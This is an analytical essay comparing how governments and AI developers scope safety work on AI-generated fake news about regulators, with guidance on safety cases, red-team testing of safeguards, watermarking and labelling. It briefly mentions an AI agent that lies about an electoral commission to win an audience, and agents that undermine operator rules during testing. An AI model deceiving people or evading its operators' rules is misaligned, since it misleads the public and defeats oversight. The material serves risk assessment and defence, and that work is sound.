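Governments and AI companies have decided what their safety teams cover, and this determines whether any of those teams would work on a forged letter from a medicines agency. Hardly any official remit mentions regulators. Coverage usually depends on broader terms, such as "institutions", "manipulation" or "society as a whole", and in several remits it also depends on who spread the false story or how much damage it could do.

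### United Kingdom

In the autumn of 2023 the British government gave two different answers within weeks. In one, it limited the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to misuse, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) acknowledged misinformation as a wider risk to society but considered such risks "best addressed by the existing international processes", such as those of the OECD and the Council of Europe, and by each country's own policies.

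The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published in November 2023, gave the new institute a much wider remit. Its four priorities for testing models included societal impacts, such as "impacts on democracy and trust in institutions", and capabilities that help malicious people, such as "large-scale disinformation campaigns". Fake news about regulators fell under both priorities, the campaigner's forgeries as disinformation and the chatbot's imaginary aviation ruling as a matter of trust in institutions, since a regulator is a public institution.

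The two answers can be reconciled, because a summit has to produce an agreement between governments, while an institute can study a subject before anyone agrees what to do about it. The institute was not a regulator, had no say over whether a company released a model, and did not aim to certify any system as safe. Fake news that erodes trust in regulators fell within its remit, so the institute might measure the problem.

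The AI Safety Institute's early work was narrower than its remit. Once it began testing models before release, it limited its misuse tests to chemical and biological capabilities and cyber attacks, because it judged that these could do large-scale harm. It kept societal impacts as a separate strand, but its misuse tests no longer covered disinformation campaigns.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later Kyle told Parliament in a statement that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always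 had, and that other parts of his department dealt with bias and discrimination (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

Neither announcement mentions misinformation, so the renaming did not expressly exclude AI-generated fake news that erodes trust in regulators. Kyle also promised protection from people who would use AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". Taken literally, this covers a campaigner who uses AI to forge a letter from a medicines agency, but not a chatbot that invents a ruling, because nobody is using the chatbot against anyone.

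Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with the 2023 remit, which gave societal impacts the same standing as security. The 2025 list of risks has no equivalent of "trust in institutions". Outside critics concentrated on defence and national security. AI Now, a research institute often critical of the AI industry, objected to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and warned about the risks of using these models in national security.

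### What the British institute still studies

The AI Security Institute kept much of its social research when it was renamed. *Our Research Agenda*, written after the change, lists six areas of risk, and different parts of the regulator case fall into four of them.

- **Human Influence** covers the use of AI to manipulate, persuade or deceive people, which could cause "large-scale social instability". The campaigner's forgeries fit here.
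- **Societal Resilience**, new in 2025, covers the effects of AI spreading through society. They include the mass distribution of AI-generated content and risks to health from unreliable output, so a chatbot that misreports a medicines agency's decisions fits here.
- **Criminal Misuse** includes fraud, and the institute plans tests of fake audio, images and video for impersonation. The deepfakes of central bank governors fit here.
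- **Autonomous Systems** covers AI that acts without meaningful human oversight. The agent that lies to win an audience is a small example, but this team concentrates on catastrophic harm.

The other two areas are cyber attacks and scientific knowledge that could help make weapons.

The AI Security Institute has continued its work on persuasion. In 2025 it reported on whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, and that December it announced that *Science* had published its study of how conversational AI changes people's minds, which had nearly 77,000 participants. According to a 2026 job advertisement, the institute wants its Human Influence team to identify "risks to human agency and wellbeing". In November 2026 it still listed both Human Influence and Societal Resilience among its research areas.

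The team's mandate covers effects on the person. A patient who rejects good medical advice because of a forged letter has been manipulated, so the team could study her. It has not been told to find out whether the agency lost the public's confidence, which is the harm Habli and McDermid describe. The institute's Challenge Fund has nonetheless supported work close to that question, a study of British fact checks by Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues. According to the summary on Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, 39 of the possible outcomes could have affected a large part or all of society.

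Under its research agenda, the institute also looks for risks that could do severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI in particular makes worse, and that a government research body is best placed to reduce. Fake news about regulators only partly meets these tests. A false vaccine story could kill people during a pandemic, but a campaigner does not need the most advanced model to write one. The last test is awkward because a government that studies how to protect confidence in its own agencies has an interest in the result.

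### United States

On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards body NIST, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directs the center's testing towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

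"Such as" leaves room for other risks, but damage to trust would be an unlikely addition to a list of weapons and cyber attacks, especially from a secretary who had just complained about censorship. The one opening is the centre's duty to assess "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' AI systems. This would give it grounds to investigate if a chatbot made in a rival country regularly told Americans, falsely, that their medicines agency had hidden deaths. It would have no such grounds if the chatbot were American, although patients who believed the claims would be in the same danger.

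People who follow the institute interpret the change in opposite ways. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. Each is right about part of the work. The centre kept testing models for dangerous capabilities, the work that MacKenzie's organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted to protect. Carvao's concern applies better to social harms, which have no obvious place in the new mission.

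The AI Action Plan's instruction to remove references to misinformation affects the advice NIST gives companies. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework hardly mentions the subject, but a companion published in 2024, the Generative AI Profile, lists "information integrity" among twelve risks and warns that false content may erode public trust in valid evidence. That is close to the loss of trust in regulators, and a product engineer could cite the profile as an official reason to list the hazard.

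The revision has been slow, and in August 2026 NIST's notice on its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still described the new version as in progress. Because the framework is voluntary, a company could still test how often its chatbot invents regulators' decisions if the word were deleted. But the engineer would lose an argument to use with a manager who thinks the test is a waste of money.

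The centre's second change of name came from the president. On 29 September 2026 the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the order's aim was to improve public opinion of the technology. The order changes the vocabulary but not the risks the centre works on.

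The centre's recent projects have focused on AI incident response. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices, published in autumn 2026, for cases in which an AI agent acts without instruction and undermines its operator's rules during training or testing. The practices would cover the agent that starts lying about an electoral commission to win an audience only if its operator had told it not to lie and it lied before release. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is also considering guidance that could reach further, covering misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. A chatbot that invents a ruling has malfunctioned, so the guidance could apply to it if NIST counts the consequences as harm.

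### European Union

European law comes closest to requiring AI companies to manage the risk in the regulator case. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must come either from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", and the harm must be able to spread at scale. An introductory passage lists examples, including damage to democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content".

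Under this definition, harm to society is enough, so nobody has to trace lost trust to an injury. In that respect it resembles option 1, the broad scope that Habli and McDermid expected to overwhelm safety engineers. The Act keeps the task manageable by limiting which models it covers. It presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, so these duties don't apply to a campaigner who uses a small text generator on his own computer, however much damage he does.

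The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A signatory must estimate this risk, decide in advance what level is acceptable, and add safeguards if the model exceeds that level.

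This covers the campaigner well, since sending fifty versions of an invented scandal to a million people is a strategic attempt to distort beliefs. It also covers a forgery meant for a few legislators with power over the agency's budget, a way of harming the agency that engineers could easily overlook. It does not cover the chatbot that misinforms a traveller, because the error isn't strategic. A company might still have to consider such errors, because the code asks signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names.

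The code's test is manipulation, regardless of whether the regulator deserves trust, so it could in principle cover fakes that flatter a failing aviation authority as well as fakes that attack a good one. That fits the wider wording, "misplaced trust or distrust through deception", better than a rule against attacks on regulators would. The code's main weakness is that signing is voluntary: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and others signed, but Meta refused. A company that does not sign still has the legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

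Another part of the Act bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Under this ban, lost trust would count only if it led someone to make a harmful decision, such as refusing a vaccine. This test is close to option 5.

### China

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so officials writing in Chinese hardly need to ask whether a forgery is a safety incident or a security event. The word also covers political stability, which puts false stories about public authorities near the centre of the subject.

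China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, lists false information that misleads the public among the risks of using AI. It also lists a group of "cognitive" risks that includes making and spreading fake news. A second version, published in September 2025, paid more attention to loss of control. Of the official accounts of AI safety described here, China's most easily covers the "fake news" half of the regulator case.

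Chinese regulations in force since January 2023 forbid people to use AI-made or AI-altered media to produce or spread fake news. Measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, prohibit "false and harmful" information, along with content that endangers national security or the socialist system. Under a technical standard, companies should test their models with a large bank of questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

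The other half of the regulator case, which is about independent regulators, fits these rules badly. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which enforces most of them, answers to the Communist Party's leadership, so it is not independent of government, and the rules protect confidence in the authorities whether or not they have earned it. In January 2020, before generative AI was involved, police in Wuhan showed the danger of letting the authorities decide what is false. They reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading false statements after he had warned colleagues about a new disease. He was largely right, and the police later withdrew the reprimand.

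### Laboratories

OpenAI once treated persuasion as one of its gravest risks. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked it alongside cybersecurity, models' ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each risk was rated from low to critical. A model rated medium for persuasion if its writing was about as convincing as typical human writing, and critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI rated GPT-4o, released in 2024, as medium. The framework barred the release of any model that still rated high after safeguards.

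In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The new version tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, significantly new because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

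Fake news that erodes trust in regulators would have trouble meeting several of these criteria. At the earlier estimate of nine deaths per million views during a pandemic, fake vaccine stories would need about 220 million views to cause 2,000 deaths. Trust also erodes slowly, and regulators can sometimes win it back. But the decision to move the subject to another team removed a precaution. Although investigators can close a campaigner's account after he has misused a model, since April 2025 the framework has had no level of persuasiveness that would delay a model until safeguards are ready.

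Google DeepMind moved the other way in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", with severe harm as a likely result. DeepMind called the threshold exploratory, which is reasonable given how little anyone knows about the effects of such models outside experiments.

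The threshold depends on how well a model changes minds, not on whether its claims are true. A model that talked people out of a vaccine using only accurate but misleading facts could therefore cross it, while a chatbot that misreported one ruling in fifty would not, however many people asked. A campaign against a medicines agency during an epidemic might count as a high-stakes context, but most forgeries documented so far are far too small to qualify.

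Anthropic has long limited its capability thresholds to weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but left them out because the company did not think the capability was well enough understood. Its usage policy prohibits misinformation, so a campaigner who used its models to write fake news about a regulator would break Anthropic's rules without crossing a threshold in its safety framework.

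These positions differ partly because the companies disagree about whether to track a risk they cannot yet measure well. DeepMind was willing to do so, while Anthropic preferred to wait. OpenAI and DeepMind both limit their frameworks to severe harm, yet within six months OpenAI removed harmful manipulation and DeepMind added it. European law narrows the practical difference. All three companies signed the code of practice, so OpenAI and Anthropic have to assess harmful manipulation for the European market even though their own frameworks leave it out. A comparison of laboratories therefore needs to cover what each has promised the European Commission as well as its own framework.

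### The remits compared

| Body | Deciding words or rule | The regulator case |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, 2023 | "Impacts on democracy and trust in institutions" | Included, as a subject of study |
| UK AI Security Institute, since February 2025 | Serious risks "with security implications" | Not named, though research on persuasion, fraud and resilience covers parts of it |
| US centre, since June 2025 | "Demonstrable risks", plus foreign influence through adversaries' AI | Excluded unless the AI system comes from an adversary |
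| EU AI Act and code of practice | Harm to "the society as a whole"; harmful manipulation | Included for the most capable models, if the campaign is deliberate and large |
| China's framework and content rules | Fake news; "false and harmful" information | Included, whether or not the authority deserves trust |
| OpenAI, April 2025 framework | Persuasion no longer tracked | Excluded; left to usage rules and investigations |
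| Google DeepMind, September 2025 framework | Manipulation with severe harm in high-stakes contexts | Included only in extreme cases |
| Anthropic, October 2024 policy | Persuasion not yet well enough understood | Excluded; left to usage rules |

No row in the table covers both deliberate forgeries and chatbots' unintentional errors while also requiring that the regulator deserve trust. The 2023 British remit came closest, but it gave the institute no power to act.

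### Who else could do the job

A harm left out of a safety remit may still be somebody's responsibility. Platforms' trust and safety teams remove or limit content that breaks the platform's rules, as Meta's did with the fake Irish news bulletin. These teams can act within hours and see how far a story has spread, but the company can change the rules whenever it likes. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users. The EU's Digital Services Act limits this freedom a little by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to public health, elections and civic discourse.

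British media law does little to restrict fake news about regulators. The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to deal with illegal content and with material harmful to children, and most lies about a regulator are neither. The Act also made it an offence to send a message that the sender knows to be false, but only if the sender intends it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to its audience. A campaigner who wants people to despise the medicines agency, without considering whether they will be harmed as a result, may not meet that condition. Election law protects candidates against false statements about their personal character, but that protection does not cover a forged report that an electoral commission destroyed ballots.

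In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced plans for a National Centre for Information Defence to counter hostile states. According to Biometric Update's *UK plans information defence centre as AI deepfake threat grows*, it will "detect, attribute and disrupt foreign information attacks". Martin (2026), in *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation*, reported that the Cabinet Office was leading the early work and that Burnham had given few details of the centre's final form. A regulator might need the centre's help if its branding were forged. Markovic (2026), in *UK gears up for fight against Russia’s disinformation machine*, quotes Burnham as saying that Russian agencies had forged the branding of 28 British organisations, including universities and the BBC.

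Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, welcomed the National Centre for Information Defence but warned that it would not address domestic misinformation. Her committee had also found Ofcom, the communications regulator, ill-equipped to deal with the problem. Civil liberties campaigners want the centre's limit kept. In Big Brother Watch's *Response to Government announcing a National Centre for Information Defence*, its director, Silkie Carlo, said that earlier government units had flagged lawful and truthful criticism by MPs and journalists as disinformation. One of those units became the National Security Online Information Team in 2023, and a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament's *National Security Online Information Team* (2025) describes its task as identifying and understanding information threats. A centre that monitored domestic speech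 about regulators would cover more of the fake news about them, but it would also be the body most likely to mistake fair criticism for disinformation.

That leaves the regulators, who know better than anyone whether they wrote a particular letter. A central bank can warn the public about a fake governor, and Ireland's electoral commission found the false bulletin within minutes. But a regulator cannot make an AI company correct a chatbot, and its denial is least persuasive to people who already distrust it. It cannot easily go to court either. In 1993 the House of Lords ruled that a county council could not sue for libel, because elected public bodies must stay open to criticism, and the same reasoning extends to government bodies. An official named in a forgery can still sue personally, but usually long after the story has done its damage.

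Suppose a man in Leeds uses a text generator to forge a letter in which the medicines agency admits hiding vaccine deaths, and half a million people see it. The new centre has no role unless a foreign state is behind him. The police have a case only if they can show that he meant to harm his readers. The platform may remove the letter, depending on its rules at the time. The AI Security Institute could study how persuasive the letter was, and the developer could close his account if it noticed the forgery. Each has part of the job, and the agency has to issue its denial without knowing which of the others will help.

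Fewer bodies are responsible for catching the chatbot's mistakes. A patient asks whether the agency has withdrawn her medicine, the chatbot wrongly tells her that it has, and she stops taking it. No platform moderator sees the conversation, nobody has committed an offence, and no hostile state is involved. The agency will probably never hear about it. Only the developer can measure how often this happens and reduce it, but none of the three laboratories' safety frameworks gives it a reason to check. For a product engineer, that is a stronger argument for listing the hazard than any definition of AI safety, because if the engineer leaves it out, nobody else may be responsible for including it.

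## Choosing controls and writing the safety case

An engineer who lists fake news about regulators as a hazard must also show that the product keeps the risk tolerably low, usually with a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. They complain that AI developers use the term without following much of the method. A developer typically tests a finished model, finds nothing dangerous and argues that it can release the model. Makers of aircraft engines also run tests, but they argue mainly from the design decisions that made a failure unlikely. A chatbot maker who took the same approach would list the hazard before deciding where the chatbot gets its facts about medicines, and would revise the entry until the product was retired.

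### Stating the loss, the hazard and the context

"Misinformation" is too vague for an entry, because nobody can test a product for it. A team that counts lost trust only as a contextual cause should name an injury as the loss, such as a patient falling seriously ill after stopping a sound medicine. The hazard is then that the product gives patients a false belief about a competent agency's decision, or helps someone else do so. A team with a broad scope can add lost trust as a separate loss, but it will need opinion surveys as well as medical data.

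The safety case's context covers the product, its users, their languages and the regulator. It should cite independent evidence that the regulator is reliable on the subject, and exclude opinion, satire and true reports. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes a whole-system approach. Here the system includes the regulator, which issues corrections, and the platforms where a forgery spreads, so the team should note what each can do and how quickly.

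Engineers then choose controls, preferring those that eliminate the hazard to those that only make it less likely or less severe. A chatbot that refused every question about medicines would eliminate its own errors, but patients would lose a useful source of information. The maker could instead remove much of the hazard, with less loss to patients, by having the chatbot look up each decision in the agency's public register and admit when it finds nothing. A named person, the risk owner, decides whether to accept the risk that remains, called the residual risk.

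### Testing the model and limiting misuse

The simplest argument about misuse is that the model cannot do the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this an inability safety case and bases it on tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer cannot make this argument about persuasive lies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports success rates from 82% to 99% when six models tried to reverse an opinion. These rates do not predict how many patients would believe a forged letter, because the paper's definition of persuasion covers changing the opinions of either people or other AI models. But a developer could hardly cite them as evidence of inability.

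The maker should test the model's willingness to forge agency letters separately from its ability to do so convincingly. To test willingness, staff ask for forged letters in many ways, sometimes with an excuse such as a novel or a training exercise, and record how often the model complies. To test ability, they switch off the safeguards, mix the resulting letters with genuine ones and ask members of the public which are real. If people do no better than chance, the maker has to rely on the safeguards.

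*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how to measure safeguards. Its hypothetical developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds classifiers, separate models that check each request and answer. The developer also bans users who keep making harmful requests and checks identities so that they cannot easily return. Paid testers then try to get around the safeguards while the developer records how long they take. Finally, the developer estimates the uplift, which is the extra risk from the protected model compared with the risk if the model did not exist.

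Suppose the campaigner needs two hours to forge a convincing letter by hand and ten minutes with an unprotected model. If safeguards add an hour, the model still saves him 50 minutes. If they add three hours, it saves him no time. But he could also switch to a rival model without safeguards, in which case the first model would give him no uplift and the public would be no safer. Low uplift from one product therefore doesn't show how many forgeries are in circulation.

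Clymer and colleagues had in mind harms that take a novice weeks of work. They acknowledge that the argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause harm, or when the harm happens too quickly for the developer to respond. A forged letter may take one request and spread within hours. Account monitoring works better against a larger campaign, because a user who asks for fifty versions of one scandal leaves a pattern. Refusals and bans do not reduce the chatbot's unintended errors. Reducing those requires better sources and regular checks of its answers.

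### Watermarks, provenance records and labels

A text watermark works by making a model slightly favour words from a secret list that changes as it writes. Suppose half of all words would be on the list by chance. If 130 words out of 200 are on it, the probability of getting that many by luck is less than one in 50,000, so someone who has the list can be confident that the model wrote the text. If 13 words out of 20 are on it, the proportion is the same, but the probability is about 13%, so the evidence is weak. Paraphrasing the text also removes much of the signal.

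A provenance record is a signed note attached to a file, recording what made the file and how it has changed. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). People can remove the record, but according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, an invisible watermark can lead a checker to a copy stored elsewhere. Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are forcing governments to rebuild digital trust* notes that a valid record does not make a picture's content true, and that a missing record does not prove the picture is fake.

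Labels tell readers that AI made something, but they can have unwanted effects. Digital Watch's *Information Quality and Integrity* (2026) summarises a conference talk by the communication researcher Pascal Schneiders, who reviewed the research. Readers notice labels selectively, tire of them, and often forget whether a story had one. A label is unlikely to change the minds of readers who already agree with a post.

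Labels can also lower trust in true content. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that nearly 5,000 participants in the United States and Britain rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling headlines false. A medicines agency that used AI to translate a genuine safety warning might therefore lose some readers' trust by labelling it as AI-translated.

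Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines that had none. Labels on AI content could have a similar effect. If most honest publishers use them, readers could be more likely to believe a forged letter after a campaigner removes the marks that identify it as AI-generated.

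### Labelling duties in the EU and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that companies supplying AI systems must tell people when they are dealing with AI and put machine-readable marks on what the systems generate. Anyone who uses a system to publish a deepfake, or text on matters of public interest such as public health, must label it visibly. The text is exempt if a competent person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Violations carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that the AI Omnibus, a law that delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, did not change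 the substance of these duties.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. It calls for at least two marking techniques, or one for plain text, because the Commission has found no single technique good enough. It exempts text under 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, from watermarking. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories.

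California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50, and legislators amended it within two months. The amendment, which CalMatters (2026) publishes in full, took effect on 30 September and extended the act to smaller providers by removing a threshold of one million monthly users. Providers must put hidden marks in images, video and audio where technically feasible, and offer a free tool that checks for them. They no longer have to offer users a visible label. From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) also requires large platforms to detect these marks and show users what they contain. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

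| Content | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Fake video of an agency's director | Hidden marks from the AI provider, visible label from the publisher | Hidden marks from the AI provider |
| Forged agency letter in plain text | Hidden mark if the text is long enough, visible label from the publisher | Not covered |
| Chatbot's wrong answer to one patient | Notice that she is talking to AI, and a hidden mark if the answer is long enough | Not covered |

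The campaigner is unlikely to label his own forgery as AI-generated. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), a press release from the California act's author on EIN Presswire, acknowledges that transparency alone cannot prevent election misinformation or fraud. Transparency has a similar limit for the patient who gets a wrong answer, because knowing that a chatbot wrote it does not tell her that it is wrong. So a maker who enters "complies with Article 50" as evidence has shown very little about the injury.

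### Detecting fakes and answering them

Regulators can look for forgeries and deny them. Britain's Electoral Commission tested a system in May 2026 that searches for fake audio and video that misrepresent candidates or mislead voters about the election. The commission does not remove posts, but it can ask platforms to do so and refer serious cases to the police. It plans to alert candidates within three hours of a post appearing, because its chief executive thinks a fake takes about that long to go viral. Ball reports that the commission does not wait to identify the culprit, which could take months.

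Staff set aside about 93% of the pilot's alerts, which was a manageable workload, but we can't judge the system's reliability without knowing how many fakes it missed. The system looks for audio and video, so it would also miss a text-only letter. In February the British government announced a framework for testing commercial deepfake detectors against realistic fraud and impersonation, which may eventually supply better figures.

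Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a manipulative technique before they meet it. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, by Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022), reports that short videos about manipulative techniques improved YouTube users' recognition of those techniques by about 5% on average. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, by John Carey and colleagues (2025), is closer to the regulator case. In its experiments in the United States and Brazil, information about how officials protect elections increased confidence in elections. Before a rumour starts, a medicines agency could similarly explain how it checks vaccines. But an agency that checks vaccines badly could also gain trust this way, so higher trust does not by itself show that the control has worked.

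A verified channel gives people one place to check whether a decision is real. Schneiders recommends making trustworthy sources easier to find instead of trying to label every deceptive AI post. An agency could publish every decision in a register and digitally sign every letter it issues. If it did this consistently, a missing signature would be a reason to doubt a supposed public announcement. It would not show that a leaked internal memo was fake, since a genuine one would probably be unsigned too. The agency should say so in advance, or officials could cite a missing signature to dismiss a real scandal.

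### A sample entry

Suppose a maker offers a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from adults in Britain. The loss is serious illness after a patient stops a sound medicine or takes a withdrawn one. The hazard is that she believes something false about the medicines agency's decisions because of the chatbot. The context includes an independent audit that found the agency's drug approvals reliable. With invented figures, the entry might look like this:

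| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot rarely misreports the agency's decisions. | It answers from the agency's register, links to the decision and admits when it finds none. | Outside pharmacists wrote 3,000 questions, a third of them about decisions from the past month. Six answers were wrong. | Maker's head of product safety |
| The chatbot gives forgers little help. | It refuses to imitate agency documents, and the maker bans users who keep asking. | Twenty testers took a median of three hours to get a usable forgery, compared with two hours by hand. | Maker's head of misuse prevention |
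| Patients can quickly check a supposed decision. | The agency keeps its register current and answers reports of forgeries, which the maker passes on. | In four joint drills, the agency published a denial within three hours. | Agency's head of communications, under a signed agreement |
| The residual risk is tolerable. | Further controls would cost far more than their benefit justifies. | The maker's estimate of remaining injuries, with its assumptions, and a list of rejected controls with their costs. | Maker's chief executive, who reviews it every six months and after any serious error |

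The residual risk includes forgeries by patient or unusually skilled users and false beliefs from conversations the maker never checks. Forgeries from other companies' models fall outside the hazard, but the entry should mention them so that nobody reads it as an estimate of all the damage from fake news.

The argument column matters because evidence rarely supports a claim without an argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case for basing its claim of no risk from new cyberattacks directly on test results. In the sample, 2,994 correct answers do not show that the chatbot will report next week's decision correctly. The link to a current register makes a correct report more likely, and a critic can check whether the link works. Habli values safety cases partly because they let people question whether the assumptions hold, for whom and under what conditions.

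### Where the entry is weaker than one for a machine

IEC 61508 sets numerical reliability targets for protective devices such as the brake on a rotating blade. At its safety integrity level 2, a device that people seldom need must fail fewer than one in 100 times when they need it. No standard gives a tolerable rate for misreporting a regulator. Six errors in 3,000 answers is 0.2%, but at that rate a chatbot that answered five million such questions a year would give 10,000 wrong answers. The test does not show how many patients would act on them.

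The last row of the sample uses a partial substitute for an agreed failure rate, taken from British safety law. The risk owner must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", but may stop adding controls when the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This still requires an estimate of the benefit, and the worked estimate of deaths from a false vaccine story varied fourfold.

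Campaigners look for ways around a model's safeguards and can learn new tricks from other users. Clymer and colleagues would keep testers at work after release and have the developer fix the safeguards or restrict the model within a month of a forecast that the risk will become too high. They chose the month arbitrarily. In their simulated example, the risk took three months to cross the limit after someone had defeated every safeguard. During an epidemic, a false story could do most of its damage in days, so the evidence about campaigners should expire early and the developer should be able to respond in much less than a month.

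The maker of the blade's brake also controls most of what happens between a fault and an injury, but the chatbot maker cannot control whether newspapers repeat a story or how much patients trusted the agency beforehand. If the agency closed its press office, the third claim in the table could fail even though the chatbot had not changed.

### How the work goes wrong

Safety engineers call a safety case "paper safety" when it merely approves a decision somebody has already made. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports that experts disagree about the method's value for advanced AI, partly because people who set out to argue that a system is safe may reason towards that conclusion. An entry that has not changed since the product's release, or has never led anyone to delay or alter the product, is probably paper safety.

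Counting refusals can make a control look more successful than it is. If a chatbot refuses 99% of requests to forge a letter and each attempt is independent, a campaigner who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. The refusal count also rises when the chatbot turns away patients who want help describing a side effect. Usable forgeries per hour of effort and wrong answers per thousand questions are better measures because they track the harm more closely.

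A control can also suppress accurate criticism. Testers can check for this by asking the chatbot to help write true but unwelcome statements, such as a summary of what investigators found about the Federal Aviation Administration and the Boeing 737 MAX. If it refuses those about as often as it refuses forgeries, it is probably reacting to hostility towards the regulator instead of falsehood. Other warning signs are frequent successful appeals from banned users and a list of "false claims" that the regulator wrote alone.

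Some makers may take credit for controls that other bodies run. An entry that cites the Electoral Commission's alerts as a safeguard is worthless if the commission does not know that the maker relies on them. The platform can also expect the AI company to prevent forgeries while the company expects the platform to remove them. The signed agreement and joint drills in the sample entry guard against this.

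The most common failure may be listing a hazard without making anyone responsible for it. Engineers keep a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and the actions meant to reduce it. If the owner is listed as "industry", "society" or a team that no longer exists, no one will notice when the evidence goes out of date. The owner should be a person with the authority to delay a release or pay for a fix.

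### When to hand the matter to someone else

A safety team should refer a case to another body when that body can reduce the harm faster, or when the dispute is not about safety. A forgery that is already spreading should go to the platform and the regulator within the hour, even if the team is still working out which model produced it. An organised campaign should go to security specialists, and an investment scam that impersonates a central bank governor should go to the police and the bank.

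If the dispute is about whether the agency hid deaths, the team should leave it to auditors, courts and journalists. *Deepfakes Are Dominating Global Elections, and Regulation Is Playing Catch-Up* (Badgi, 2026) finds that even governments struggle to tell political expression from deception before it reaches voters. A chatbot maker has less authority than a government to decide such a question, and it has a commercial interest in ending the argument quickly.

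A risk is transferred only when the other body accepts it. The Electoral Commission's chief executive doubts that his organisation is the right place for large-scale monitoring of social media, so if a maker just sent its concerns there, nobody might act on them. Until another body accepts a risk in writing, it should stay in the maker's hazard log under a named owner. The chatbot's own errors should stay in the log permanently, because only the maker can correct them.
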